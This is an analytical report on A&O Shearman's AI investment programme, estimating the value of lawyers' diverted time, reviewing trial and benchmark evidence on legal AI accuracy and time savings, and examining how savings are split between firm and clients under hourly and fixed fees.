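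But this is hard to reward fairly. If managers count the prompts each lawyer adds to a shared library, they will soon have hundreds of nearly identical ones. If they count how often colleagues use each prompt, a simple one for summarising emails may score higher than an excellent one for a rare type of merger. If they count hours, a slow worker gets more credit than a quick one. Shoosmiths has already replaced its prompt target with certificates, which City AM describes as a move towards measuring quality.

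Rewarding general use of AI can encourage lawyers to use it even when it saves no time. A lawyer who knows that an appraisal will mention AI can ask Harvey to summarize a two-page letter, skim the summary, and then read the letter anyway. The firm still records another use of the tool. Managers may also want usage to stay high for publicity, because A&O Shearman already publishes how many of its partners and lawyers use its tools each month.

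Wakeling responds to this sort of criticism by saying that the firm wants to redesign its service, and wanting to discuss the work and price with clients from the start fits that aim. For a bank that needs to review thousands of loans, a redesigned service might mean a fixed price, software that reads every document, and a small team of lawyers for the difficult ones. The number of prompts would then matter very little. The firm could instead judge the team by whether the bank got correct answers on time and whether the job made money.

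An associate can't redesign a service alone, however, because partners usually decide what to offer a client and how to charge for it. A bonus for using AI may persuade an associate to try a new tool, but a partner who is content with hourly billing can still leave the service unchanged. The appraisal rule will help with Wakeling's aim only if it also affects partners' pay or if partners have another reason to change.

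Lawyers also need to be willing to share what they know. LawFuel points out that the firm is asking them to build technology that could eventually make many of them unnecessary. Mischo disagrees, telling Chronicle.lu that lawyers' judgment and client relationships "will matter more, not less". An unconvinced associate can record 48 hours, write down the obvious rules and keep the most valuable ones private. The time sheet would not show that anything was missing, though a colleague might notice when testing the playbook on difficult contracts.

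### Oversight of the tools

Internal governance committees oversee how A&O Shearman uses AI across its offices and practices, but its lawyers remain responsible for the advice. Wakeling told Microsoft in 2024 that the lawyer would be "augmented, not displaced". The firm built risk management into ContractMatrix from the beginning.

Oversight was easier with one main product and one central team. If 40 practices each finished two tools a year, by the end of the five-year programme the committees would be responsible for 400 tools, each with its own playbook, test documents and version of the law. Somebody has to check each tool before lawyers rely on it, decide which offices may use it, and withdraw it when the law changes. If its author has left the firm by then, the committees also have to find another lawyer who understands the tool well enough to do this.

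An AI tool can also reveal confidential information. A loans practice can improve its playbook by studying the terms that banks accepted in recent deals. But if a lawyer acting for a borrower can use the tool to find out what a particular bank conceded last year, the firm may have revealed that bank's private information. Removing names doesn't always solve this, because an unusual term can identify a deal. The people who approve the tool therefore need to check what information went into it as well as whether its answers are right.

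It is harder to hold individual lawyers responsible for their work when one practice uses another's tool. An antitrust lawyer knows the rules well enough to check a filing analysis. A takeover lawyer who runs the same analysis late at night before a deal is signed may not notice that a country is missing from the list, but is still responsible for the advice. To catch such errors, the firm could require an antitrust specialist to approve every list, though this would take up some of the time the tool saved.

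The committees' members and powers are not public, so it is unclear whether they can stop a practice from releasing a tool. The firm has announced no targets for what the tools should achieve, no list of the products that practices will build, and no penalty for practices that miss the 3% minimum. The lack of a penalty could matter a great deal, because the practices with the most client work are the most likely to miss the minimum. Their partners will probably bring in the most money that year, and the other partners, who share the same profit pool, may be reluctant to punish them.

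## What the $1.1 billion is made of

A&O Shearman says that most of the $1.1 billion is lawyers' time, which Chronicle.lu contrasts with direct spending. The firm has not published the exact share or the value it assigns to an hour. Outsiders can make rough estimates from the firm's revenue, its number of lawyers and the fees that similar firms charge.

### Three per cent of revenue

The simplest estimate assumes that a practice loses 3% of its fees when it gives up 3% of its time. On annual revenue of $3.7 billion, that is $111 million a year. LawFuel makes the same calculation and gets about $555 million over five years if revenue stays flat. That is just over half of the $1.1 billion, so it would barely count as "most", the firm's word. The other $545 million, or $109 million a year, would be for technology and staff.

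According to PwC's *Law Firm Survey 2025* (2025), the ten largest international firms based in the UK spend an average of 3.5% of their fee income on IT. For A&O Shearman that would be about $130 million a year, so an extra $109 million would nearly double its IT spending. At a hypothetical $250,000 per developer, the extra money would pay for more than 400 developers, while Wakeling's group had 30 people in 2025. The firm may be counting technology it would have bought anyway, or it may value the lawyers' time at more than $555 million.

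It could reach a higher value if revenue grows or if practices go beyond the 3% minimum. PwC found average growth of 5.7% among the ten largest firms, excluding one (presumably A&O Shearman) because an international merger had distorted its figures.

The firm might also use list rates, the hourly prices it sets before discounts and write-offs. PwC reports that 36% of the UK's 100 largest firms have unplanned write-offs of 15% or more. Thomson Reuters found that law firms collect roughly the same amount per hour whether they set high rates and discount them heavily or set lower rates and hold to them. A firm that used list rates and raised its prices and discounts together would therefore report a larger AI investment for the same work.

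The table shows what each assumption does to the total. All the figures are estimates, and the 4% and the 15% are only illustrations.

| Assumption | Value of time over five years | Share of $1.1bn | Left for technology and staff, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of flat revenue | $555m | 50% | $109m |
| Revenue grows 5.7% a year after the first year | $622m | 57% | $96m |
| List rates, of which the firm collects only 85% | $653m | 59% | $89m |
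| Practices give 4% of their time | $740m | 67% | $72m |
| All three changes together | $976m | 89% | $25m |

The last row leaves about as much each year as Goodwin has set aside for AI products. That seems a more natural budget for A&O Shearman, which has chosen to build through partnerships, but nothing it has published rules out the first row.

The firm almost certainly doesn't value the time at what it pays its lawyers. PwC puts fee-earners' pay, excluding equity partners, at 27.3% of the largest firms' global fee income. At that ratio, 3% of A&O Shearman's fee-earner pay would be about $30 million a year, or $152 million over five years. Practices would have to spend about 11% of their time on AI for that time, valued at pay, to make up half of the $1.1 billion.

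### The price of an hour

A second estimate starts from the number of hours. A&O Shearman's *About us* lists nearly 4,000 lawyers. If each has 1,600 billable hours a year, 3% of those hours is 192,000 a year, or 960,000 over five years. Each hour is then worth $578 if the time is worth $555 million, or $1,146 if it accounts for all $1.1 billion.

Both prices depend heavily on the assumed hours. With the lower published count of 3,105 lawyers, the prices rise to $745 and $1,476. The assumed 1,600 billed hours per lawyer is also above the averages PwC found in the UK offices of the ten largest firms, which were 1,125 for full equity partners and 1,462 for qualified lawyers below partner level. If A&O Shearman's 710 partners and 3,290 other lawyers bill those averages, the prices are $660 and $1,307.

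The lower figure in each pair is close to what such firms earn. The ten largest firms in PwC's data earned £496 per chargeable hour in the UK, or about $669 at the exchange rate A&O Shearman used in its announcement. This is an average of fees actually earned, including the cheaper hours of trainees and paralegals, so it is a better comparison than a partner's advertised rate.

American rates are much higher. Wolters Kluwer (2025) reports that New York partners average $1,972 an hour and associates $1,214. At the top of that market, Above the Law (2026) found that the New York firm Davis Polk charged an average of $1,931.78 an hour across all its lawyers for a month's work on the Spirit Airlines bankruptcy. It charged $1,410 an hour for lawyers two years out of law school. So $1,146 would be an ordinary price for an associate's hour in New York, but only about 650 of A&O Shearman's lawyers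 report to a US office.

The firm's revenue is a stronger reason to doubt the $1,146 hourly price. At that rate, 4,000 lawyers billing 1,600 hours each would bring in $7.3 billion a year, about twice what the firm earns. Time could account for the whole $1.1 billion only if the firm counted many more hours or priced them well above what clients pay.

The firm may well be counting more hours. If the 3% applies to all working time, the associate in the earlier example owes 63 hours a year instead of 48. Across 4,000 lawyers, that makes 1.26 million hours in five years. At $578 an hour they would be worth $728 million, although the firm would be applying a client rate to hours that no client was going to pay for.

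Rising rates also add to the total. Global Legal Post's *US firms see revenue grow in 2025 driven by rising billing rates* describes a Wells Fargo survey in which large American firms raised their standard rates by an average of 9.6% in 2025. If A&O Shearman assumed similar rises, an hour in the fifth year would be valued at 44% more than an hour in the first, and the total for 3% of time would reach $672 million with no increase in hours worked.

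### Paid hours and spare hours

The firm can value an hour at much more than its opportunity cost, the fees that the hour would otherwise have earned.

Suppose two associates each spend 48 hours on a new tool. One works in a takeover practice that is turning clients away, so the firm loses 48 hours of fees. The other has 1,450 hours of client work against an annual target of 1,600, so the firm loses almost nothing. At $578 an hour, each still adds about $28,000 to the value of the AI strategy.

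Large firms seem to have plenty of spare hours. PwC estimates that qualified lawyers below partner level in the UK offices of the ten largest firms had spare capacity of 10.6% in 2025, up from 7.0% the year before. If PwC measures this against target hours, an average of 1,462 hours implies a target of about 1,635. The average lawyer would have been about 170 hours short, more than three times what the 3% rule requires. A year earlier, the Law Society Gazette reported that these firms were raising their targets by 2–3% for most grades.

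The most experienced of these lawyers had the most time to spare. Those with nine or more years in practice billed 1,375 hours, 8.3% fewer than the year before, while those with one or two years billed 1,521, slightly more than before. This helps with the 3% rule, because the senior associates know more about the law that the tools have to cover. Practice heads have a reason to give AI work to juniors, whose hours are cheaper, but using an hour that would otherwise be idle costs the firm little, whatever the lawyer's usual rate.

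These are averages for British offices, so a busy practice may have no spare hours. A&O Shearman doesn't publish its own figures. Demand was also stronger in the United States, where the Wells Fargo survey found that billable hours rose 3.5% in 2025. Not all spare time is usable, either. A lawyer waiting for the other side's comments on a contract may unexpectedly have a free afternoon, which is enough time to read a few test documents but not to design a tool.

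If clients would have bought all the diverted hours, the firm gives up $111 million a year, nearly all of it profit. That costs a partner earning the average $2.9 million about $200,000 a year. If clients would have bought only half the hours, the firm gives up about $55 million a year.

AI could reduce the loss further. The UK's 100 largest firms now expect it to save an average of 16% of chargeable hours, up from 11% in PwC's previous survey. If it does, and clients don't send enough new work to fill those hours, lawyers will have far more than 3% of their time free. The 3% rule would then cost the partners very little, though the shortage of work would be a bigger problem.

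### What the other 97% must earn

$1.1 billion spread evenly over five years is $220 million a year, about 6% of revenue and 14% of the $1.6 billion profit before tax that A&O Shearman reported for the year to April 2026. If the firm really lost or spent that much and got nothing back, the average partner's share of profit would fall from $2.9 million to about $2.5 million.

If all the diverted hours come from paid work, the firm has to earn 3.1% more from each remaining hour to avoid a loss, because 97% of the hours must bring in what 100% did before (100 / 97 = 1.031). To cover the whole $220 million, including technology and staff, it has to earn about 6.1% more from the remaining hours, which would otherwise bring in $3.59 billion.

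The associate from the earlier examples brings in £360 an hour after discounts and unpaid bills. With 1,552 hours left for clients instead of 1,600, the associate needs to bring in £371 an hour to replace the lost fees, or £382 to cover a proportionate share of the whole programme.

Neither increase looks large next to recent price rises. PwC's ten largest firms earned 10.5% more per hour in the UK in 2025 than in 2024. But A&O Shearman would presumably have raised its prices without the AI strategy, so only extra income or savings from the tools can count as a return on it.

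A tool produces that income more easily when the client pays a fixed fee than when the client pays by the hour. The loan documents, for example, have a fixed fee of £40,000 and used to need 80 hours. If a tool lets the lawyers finish in 77.6 hours, the fee stays the same and the 2.4 hours they save are the 3% they gave up. If the client pays by the hour, the bill also falls by 3%, and the firm has to raise its hourly rate to make up the difference. It could argue that the work is now better or quicker, but the client has to agree.

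The calculation also assumes that the gains start at once, which is unlikely because lawyers have to build and test a tool before it saves time. If the first two years bring no gain, lawyers must earn 5.2% more from their remaining hours in the last three years to replace five years of lost fees, or 10.2% more to cover the full $1.1 billion. A good tool may keep saving time after 2031, though, and software licence income or spare capacity would reduce how much more lawyers have to earn. If half the diverted hours were spare, the increase needed to replace lost fees, assuming gains start at once, would fall from 3.1% to about 1.5%.

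### Time and cash

Kirkland's $500 million is cash and leaves out its lawyers' time, so the two firms' totals can't be compared directly. LawFuel concludes that nobody outside A&O Shearman can tell how its commitment compares "in dollars that leave the building".

Other firms could announce similar figures for schemes they already have, without their lawyers doing anything differently. If the more than 1,000 associates and counsel at Ropes & Gray all used their 100-hour AI allowance, and the firm valued those hours at Wolters Kluwer's average rate for New York associates, it could announce an AI investment of $121 million a year, or more than $600 million over five years.

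A&O Shearman doesn't always put a dollar value on its lawyers' time. Its latest annual results report $5.2 million of charitable donations and work on 900 free legal cases, but give no value for the hours worked. At $578 an hour, the almost 120,000 hours of free work it recorded in the year to April 2025 would be worth $69 million, many times its cash donations.

There is still a good case for calling the time an investment, because the partners give up income now for tools that may bring in money for years, much as they would if they bought software. Lawyers' knowledge is also the hardest part of a specialist tool to buy. A&O Shearman says of its products that combining legal and technical expertise "creates a more evolved product". Hiring outside lawyers for 192,000 hours a year would cost the firm about $128 million at the average fee in PwC's survey.

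Pricing the hours should also lead to better decisions. The loan-checking tool in the earlier example took 3,000 hours to build and maintain for a year. At $578 an hour, that costs about $1.7 million, so the practice should buy a similar product if one is available for $1 million. A practice head who treats lawyers' time as free would still choose to build the tool. If the practice is short of work, however, building may be cheaper, because most of those hours would otherwise have earned nothing.

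## Do the tools save time and get the law right?

In September 2026, 96% of A&O Shearman's partners and 93% of its lawyers used its AI tools, according to Chronicle.lu. They completed more than 558,000 activities in ContractMatrix and Harvey. That is very roughly 140 for each of the firm's 4,000 lawyers, or about six per working day. In the first Harvey trial, lawyers had averaged about one question a week.

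The tools have become part of everyday work, but these figures don't measure whether the work got quicker or better. The firm has not defined an "activity", which might be a request to shorten an email or a search through a thousand contracts. The percentages probably include anyone who used a tool once in the month. Some lawyers may also have opened the tools to help their appraisals.

Sales are slightly better evidence, because clients pay with their own money. Chronicle.lu reported that demand for "ContractMatrix AI services" grew ninefold in the year before the announcement. Other coverage reportedly said that revenue grew ninefold and was in the "tens of millions" of dollars. Demand is the safer reading, but it could mean enquiries, signed contracts or heavier use by existing customers.

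If revenue did grow ninefold to between $20 million and $99 million, it was between $2 million and $11 million a year earlier. Even $99 million is less than 3% of the firm's $3.7 billion revenue. The income probably includes fees for lawyers' work as well as licences. ContractMatrix had just over 40 large customers in April 2025, so even $20 million would average about $500,000 each, which is a lot for contract software alone.

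A client may buy the software because it works, because a regulator's deadline is close, or because the client trusts the firm. Renewals would be better evidence than first sales that the software works, since by then the client's lawyers have had a year to find the mistakes. The firm has not published a renewal rate.

### Two to three hours a week

Harvey claims in its customer story about the firm that staff save an average of two to three hours a week on routine tasks such as summarising, analysis and translation. It does not say who measured this, how many people were asked or timed, or whether the figure allows for checking the output. Wakeling gave Reuters almost the same estimate in February 2023, when most lawyers were barely using the tool. Harvey's version dates from late 2024 at the earliest and may just repeat the estimate from the launch.

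The claimed saving of two and a half hours a week is not absurd, since at September's level of use each activity would have to save between four and five minutes. Over 46 weeks, each lawyer would save 115 hours, more than twice the 48 hours that the 3% rule takes from a 1,600-hour target. If the claim were accurate, the existing tools would already have freed enough time to build the new ones.

The firm may have surveyed its lawyers, which is the usual way to get a figure like this. Surveys of AI users tend to produce positive results. In a field study by Chien and Kim, summarised in *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026), 90% of legal aid professionals who had AI tools for a month reported higher productivity. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) adds that participants who received personal support with the tools reported better results than those who did not.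 Participants were judging their own work and could not know how long it would have taken without AI. Randomised trials avoid this problem by timing people with and without the tool.

### What happens in controlled trials

The most relevant trial for A&O Shearman was in a very different area of law. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool for checking debt claims in Los Angeles. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a claim. Before granting one to a company that has bought an old debt, the court must check that the papers prove who has owned the debt, how much the debtor owes and when the debtor last paid. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case for this, and the average file in the study was 55 pages long.

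The researchers designed the tool with the court's own attorneys and judges, who helped turn the statute into precise questions. A&O Shearman's lawyers are doing much the same for the module on the EU banking directive. For each question, the tool finds the relevant pages, and a language model picks out quotations that might answer it. A program discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the file. The model then writes a recommendation with links to the remaining quotations.

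After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with a limit of ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned some students to use the tool for all their cases and the rest to work without it. Students with the tool judged about 94% of the legal requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, and took 26% less time, saving about a minute and a half per case.

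The gains were largest where the answer was a single fact buried in many pages. Students with the tool made 62% fewer errors in finding the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt. Worledge and colleagues found no statistically significant gain in accuracy or speed in tracing the chain of ownership, which takes more reasoning. A review of old loans requires both finding facts, such as the French subsidiary in an amendment, and reasoning about them, such as deciding whether the purchase counts as lending.

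Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Students with the tool caught nine of the 11 most serious defects and those without it caught eight, a difference that could easily be chance with so few defects. A law firm would care a great deal about how many serious defects are caught, because missing one can lose the client a deal, while a false alarm wastes a few minutes of a lawyer's time.

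The trial is also relevant to A&O Shearman's promise that a lawyer checks everything. The students caught most of the tool's mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. On most requirements, students with the tool were only one to three percentage points more accurate than the tool alone, and on one requirement they were slightly less accurate. No one has run the same trial with experienced finance lawyers, who should do better than students with 80 minutes of training.

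In another 2026 trial, on research and writing, Nicholas Bednar, Daniel Schwarcz and two colleagues at the University of Minnesota gave about 100 law students an unfamiliar point of property law and five sources. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that students who used AI to combine the sources into a memo did 50% to 70% better work and finished sooner. Everyone then had to apply the law to a client's problem without AI, and the students who had used it earlier still did better.

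In the last task, everyone had 20 minutes to revise their own memo with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weak memos often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse, which is a warning for a firm of specialists. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose author commented on a draft of the study, calls this pattern a levelling effect. The researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or very short of time, but lawyers are normally both on the night before a deal is signed.

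The best-known trial was published in 2026, but its 127 students did the work in October 2024 (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, *AI-Powered Lawyering*). Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* describes the design. Each student did six assignments typical of a first- or second-year associate: two without AI, two with an OpenAI reasoning model called o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI, a legal product that searches legal sources before it answers. Lawyers marked the work without knowing which tool, if any, the student had used.

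Both tools cut the time on five of the six assignments. Vincent saved 14% to 37% and o1-preview saved 12% to 28%, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). The published paper gives productivity gains of 50% to 130%, which are larger because they also reflect quality. A 37% cut in time alone would raise output per hour by only 59%.

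Quality rose on four of the six assignments, most of them connected with disputes. It did not rise on the only transactional assignment, drafting a confidentiality agreement, which is the closest of the six to what ContractMatrix does. But one short agreement is weak evidence about loan documents, and the models are now two years old. Two law firms and the two universities paid for the trial. OpenAI and Vincent's owner, vLex, gave free access to their products but no money.

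Taken at face value, these trials make A&O Shearman's claim that ContractMatrix cuts review time by 30% quite believable for suitable documents, but they don't support applying that figure to a lawyer's whole week. All the participants were students, who know less law than the firm's associates and so have more to gain. The assignments were also self-contained, whereas associates spend much of their day on calls, negotiating and waiting for other people.

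### AI products against lawyers

Benchmarks test the AI's work without a person correcting it. In October 2026 Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, ran Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks.

A full pass is a demanding standard for a long task, because a single mistake means failing. A senior lawyer might correct the mistake in ten minutes or have to reread every document to find it. Either way, a firm that planned to send an agent's work to clients unchecked would have to redo most of it.

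AI does far better on self-contained questions. In a Stanford study published in June 2026, 16 law professors and AI models including Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 40 questions on contract law. According to Leodex's *Stanford Study*, the AI answers won about 75% of nearly 3,000 blind comparisons. Reviewers marked 3.5% of the AI answers as potentially harmful, compared with 12% of the professors' answers.

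Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared AI products with practising lawyers in July 2025. Six large American law firms helped write 200 research questions typical of private practice. Three legal research products, ChatGPT and lawyers from an American firm answered them. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers blind. Accuracy counted for half the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40% and presentation for 10%.

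The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the products averaged 80% and the lawyers 71%, though the lawyers' figure comes from a press release by Alexi, one of the companies tested. The lawyers still did better on four of the ten types of question, especially where the answer depended on context or judgment. They also tended to write shorter answers, which lost marks when the reference answer included more, though a client might have preferred the shorter ones.

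Scores fell by an average of 14 points when a question involved the law of more than one jurisdiction. There were only 14 such questions, and ChatGPT's scores did not fall, so this is a weak result. It still matters to A&O Shearman because its antitrust agent covers more than 130 jurisdictions and its loan module must handle each EU country's version of the directive.

Vendors could see their results and withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its scores private. Vendors whose products do badly are more likely to withdraw, so the published scores probably overstate how well the tools on the market perform.

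Harvey was the top performer in an earlier Vals study, published in February 2025, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. AI beat the lawyers on four of the seven tasks, as Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025* (2025) notes. The lawyers were clearly better at multi-step research in EDGAR, the database of American company filings. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) gives their score as 70.1%, against 55.2% for the only AI product that tried the task. ContractMatrix was in neither study.

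Nearly all of this evidence concerns American law, but Linklaters tested general models on English law. Its questions would normally need a specialist lawyer about two years qualified. Senior lawyers at the firm marked the answers out of ten, with up to five marks for substance, three for supporting law and two for clarity. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI's 'marked improvements' on legal questions* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 scored at least six, while the older GPT-4 scored 3.2.

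Linklaters concluded that the models could be useful for a first draft or a cross-check, but that nobody should use them for English-law advice without expert supervision. The models were better at summarising well-known law than at applying it to facts or interpreting clauses. Their strong tendency to give a clear answer also made their answers sound too certain. Newer models have since replaced both leading models, so the marks are out of date. The weakness in interpreting clauses is worth retesting because a contract tool has to interpret them.

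### Invented cases and misread ones

Researchers have measured how often legal AI gets the law or its sources wrong, but each group counted something different. The table gives the main results, newest publication first.

| What they tested | Published | Error rate | What counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 on Japanese bar exam essays | April 2026 | 31–35% of references | The model invented or misquoted a law or precedent |
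| Google's NotebookLM, with a small set of legal briefs | January 2026 | 66% of answers | Any problem, including missing context |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 2024 | 33% of answers | A false statement about the law or its source |
| Lexis+ AI | 2024 | 17% of answers | Same |
| GPT-4, without a legal database | 2024 | 43% of answers | Same |

The 2024 figures come from a Stanford team, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*. They are out of date because, as LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out, the tests came before Lexis launched Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw launched CoCounsel in August 2025. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (August 2026) still cites the old figures, repeating that legal research systems go wrong in about one query in six. There appears to be no comparable independent test of the newer products,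 so nobody outside the two companies can say how far the rate has fallen.

The error rate has not fallen to zero. In April 2026 an American appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that prominent law firms were still filing documents with hallucinations that month. These cases show that the problem persists in firms with money and good tools, but we can't calculate an error rate from them because nobody counts the briefs without errors.

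Access to the right documents helps a lot, though not always enough. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), the source of the o3 result in the table, found that hallucinations became less common when the models had the text of the relevant laws. In the Schwarcz trial, the 2024 assignments that students completed with Vincent contained three hallucinations in total, compared with 11 in those completed with o1-preview. NotebookLM also answered from supplied documents when experienced public defenders sent it 100 queries, but *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) lists a failure to deal with legal nuance among the main faults.

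Some of the errors that remain are misreadings of real cases. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender gives the example of asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The Westlaw or Lexis assistant might reply that the state's courts are split and cite a real case that does not say that. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should check whether the source supports the claim.

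Contract review rarely depends on case citations, so none of these rates applies directly to ContractMatrix. The equivalent error there is misreading or overlooking a clause. The best independent comparison is the Los Angeles tool, which on its own judged about 93% of requirements correctly using GPT-4.1, already an old model when the study came out. Given that result, the firm's claim of more than 95% for its Analyze module with expert-written playbooks sounds plausible.

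### Specialist tools against general models

A&O Shearman bases its strategy on its claim, quoted by Harris-Davison, that AI has "the most meaningful impact" when legal teams build their expertise into the system. No published study seems to have tested this claim by comparing a tool built by specialist lawyers with a good general model on the same task.

The Vals study came closest, but its results give the firm only modest support. The three legal products and ChatGPT were equally accurate, at about 80%. The legal products scored six points higher on their sources, which Vals attributes to their databases. But these were research products covering all of American law, and Vals sent each question as a single request, without the built-in workflows that would contain most of a specialist's knowledge. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the value of legal databases than for the value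 of a finance partner's expertise.

The Schwarcz trial compared Vincent, a legal product, with a general model, but the two differed in more than legal content. According to the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry, 2024), Vincent ran on GPT-4o, while the general model was a newer type that works through a problem before answering. The general model improved quality more. Legal features may add little, or Vincent's weaker underlying model may have hidden a large benefit. The Los Angeles trial tested a tool that contained specialists' knowledge, but only against people with no AI.

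A proper test would compare the loan module with the same language model given only a lawyer's own short instructions. A&O Shearman could take old loan files and have two specialists agree the right answers in advance. It would then randomly assign finance lawyers who had not worked on the module to review the files with one or the other. Assessors who did not know which group had produced an answer would mark it, counting missed problems separately from false alarms. The firm would time each review until the lawyer was willing to sign off the loan.

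The test would need to be fairly large. Suppose lawyers with the general model miss the problem in 10% of loans that have one, and lawyers with the module miss it in 5%. Each group would have to review about 430 loans with a real or planted problem for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At two hours a loan, the two groups' reviews would take 1,720 hours, and the specialists would need another 1,720 hours to agree on the answers. The total is less than 2% of the 192,000 hours that the 3% rule should produce in a year.

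Time saved would matter as much as accuracy. If the module took 3,000 hours to build and saved 20 minutes a loan compared with the general model, it would have to process 9,000 loans, or 1,500 from each of six banks, to save as many hours as it took to build. The firm should also repeat the test whenever it changes the model. If the module's lead over the general model shrinks each time, the next practice should probably buy a general tool and spend its hours on something else.

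J.J. Prescott, one of Schwarcz's co-authors, told Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025) that he hopes law firms will run this sort of evaluation themselves. A&O Shearman is unusually well placed to do so because it has its own software, thousands of old files and lawyers who now have to spend time on AI. It also has a commercial reason to hesitate, since it sells the tools and the evaluation might show no advantage to using them.

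## Who gains when legal work takes less time

Most of A&O Shearman's fees still depend on billable hours, and its partners are paying for AI largely with that income. If the tools work, many jobs will need fewer hours. Who gains depends on how the firm charges for each job and what its lawyers do with the time they save.

### One job under three fees

Suppose a job takes 100 hours. The firm charges $800 an hour and has costs of $300 an hour, so the client pays $80,000 and the firm makes a $50,000 profit. An AI tool then cuts the job to 70 hours, including the time lawyers spend checking its output.

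If the client pays by the hour, the bill falls by $24,000. The firm's costs fall by only $9,000, so its profit drops to $35,000. If the client has agreed a fixed fee of $80,000, the client saves nothing and the firm's profit rises to $59,000.

They could also agree on a lower fixed fee. The tool has cut costs by $9,000, so any fee between $71,000 and $80,000 leaves both sides better off. At the midpoint of $75,500, each gains $4,500.

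| Fee | Client pays | Client saves | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $80,000 | – | $50,000 |
| Hourly, with AI | $56,000 | $24,000 | $35,000 |
| Unchanged fixed fee, with AI | $80,000 | $0 | $59,000 |
| Shared fixed fee, with AI | $75,500 | $4,500 | $54,500 |

These profits assume that costs fall with hours. If the lawyers have no other work to do, the 30 hours saved still cost the firm $9,000. Profit under hourly billing is then $26,000. Under the unchanged fixed fee it is $50,000, the same as before, and any discount reduces it by the same amount.

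If the firm can sell the 30 hours to another client at the usual rate, it earns an extra $15,000 in profit. Under hourly billing, the firm then ends up with $50,000, the same as before. Under a fixed fee, it could cut the fee to $56,000 without losing anything. A busy practice can therefore afford a much larger discount than a quiet one.

The firm could instead raise its hourly rate. To make a $50,000 profit on 70 hours of work, with costs of $21,000, it would have to charge about $1,014 an hour, 27% more than before. The client's total bill would still be $9,000 lower, but a client who compares firms by their hourly rates might never look at the total.

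The firm can't simply bill for the old 100 hours. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, published guidance on this in October 2026 (summarised in Rose 2026, *Law Society*). A solicitor who charges by time may bill only for time actually and properly spent, including time spent operating the AI system, checking its output and revising the result. A firm can add a separate technology charge if it explains the charge and the client agrees in advance.

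### What clients want and what they pay

A&O Shearman's income from fixed fees rose 15% in two years, or about 7% a year, partly because of AI. Higher prices could explain much of the rise, since the largest UK-based firms earned 10.5% more per hour in Britain in 2025 alone. The shift to fixed fees is also slow. If, for illustration, fixed fees now brought in 30% of the firm's revenue, and total revenue stayed flat, they would bring in about 43% after five more years at the same pace. The firm would still earn most of its money by the hour when the AI programme ends.

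LawFuel expects clients to stop accepting fixed fees that give the firm a larger profit once they find out how little time the work now takes. Harris-Davison reported that Wakeling wants earlier talks with clients about "the economics", and LawFuel's prediction is a good reason to have them. A client who agrees to share the gain at the start is less likely to feel cheated later. But the firm also takes a risk by agreeing early. If it accepts $75,500 and the tool saves only ten hours instead of 30, its profit is $48,500, less than it made without AI. Wakeling did not say in the statement how the firm would split any savings.

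Some clients are already asking law firms to share the savings from AI. In Legal Futures' *Law firms must share AI savings with clients, warn GCs* (2026), three senior in-house lawyers describe what they want from law firms. James Kachel, the general counsel (chief in-house lawyer) of the catering company Compass Group, said that its legal costs for buying several businesses in recent years had not fallen far enough, although its regular law firms were investing heavily in AI.

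Fiona Day, deputy general counsel at Lloyds Banking Group, said the bank now asks firms whether they use AI and wants them to be open about the savings. It also makes firms pitch on standard forms so that it can compare their prices. Day thought fees might eventually depend on the risk or the outcome of the work. On a loan review, for example, a bank might pay for each loan the firm signs off, and pay more for difficult ones.

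Three lawyers at one event can't speak for all large clients, and Kachel's complaint doesn't rule out some fall in costs. But it is plausible that many clients have seen little benefit, because prices have risen. If a firm charges 10.5% more per hour, a job has to take 9.5% less time before the bill starts to fall. In the example above, the same price rise would cut the client's saving under hourly billing from $24,000 to about $18,000.

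A&O Shearman's flat revenue doesn't show who gained from faster work. Clients may have paid less for each job, or the firm may have done fewer jobs after so many partners left.

Clients can also take work away from law firms, as AT&T has done by moving thousands of hours in-house. Day expected firms that were slow to adopt AI to lose clients. All three lawyers still saw a market for expensive specialist advice, which is better for a firm's work on large takeovers than for its routine contract work.

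### Hour targets and junior jobs

If every job takes 30% less time, an associate with a target of 1,600 billable hours needs 43% more jobs to reach it. With the same number of jobs, the associate bills 1,120 hours and probably loses a bonus. This gives the associate a good reason to avoid using the tool, or to spend the saved time polishing a memo that was already good enough.

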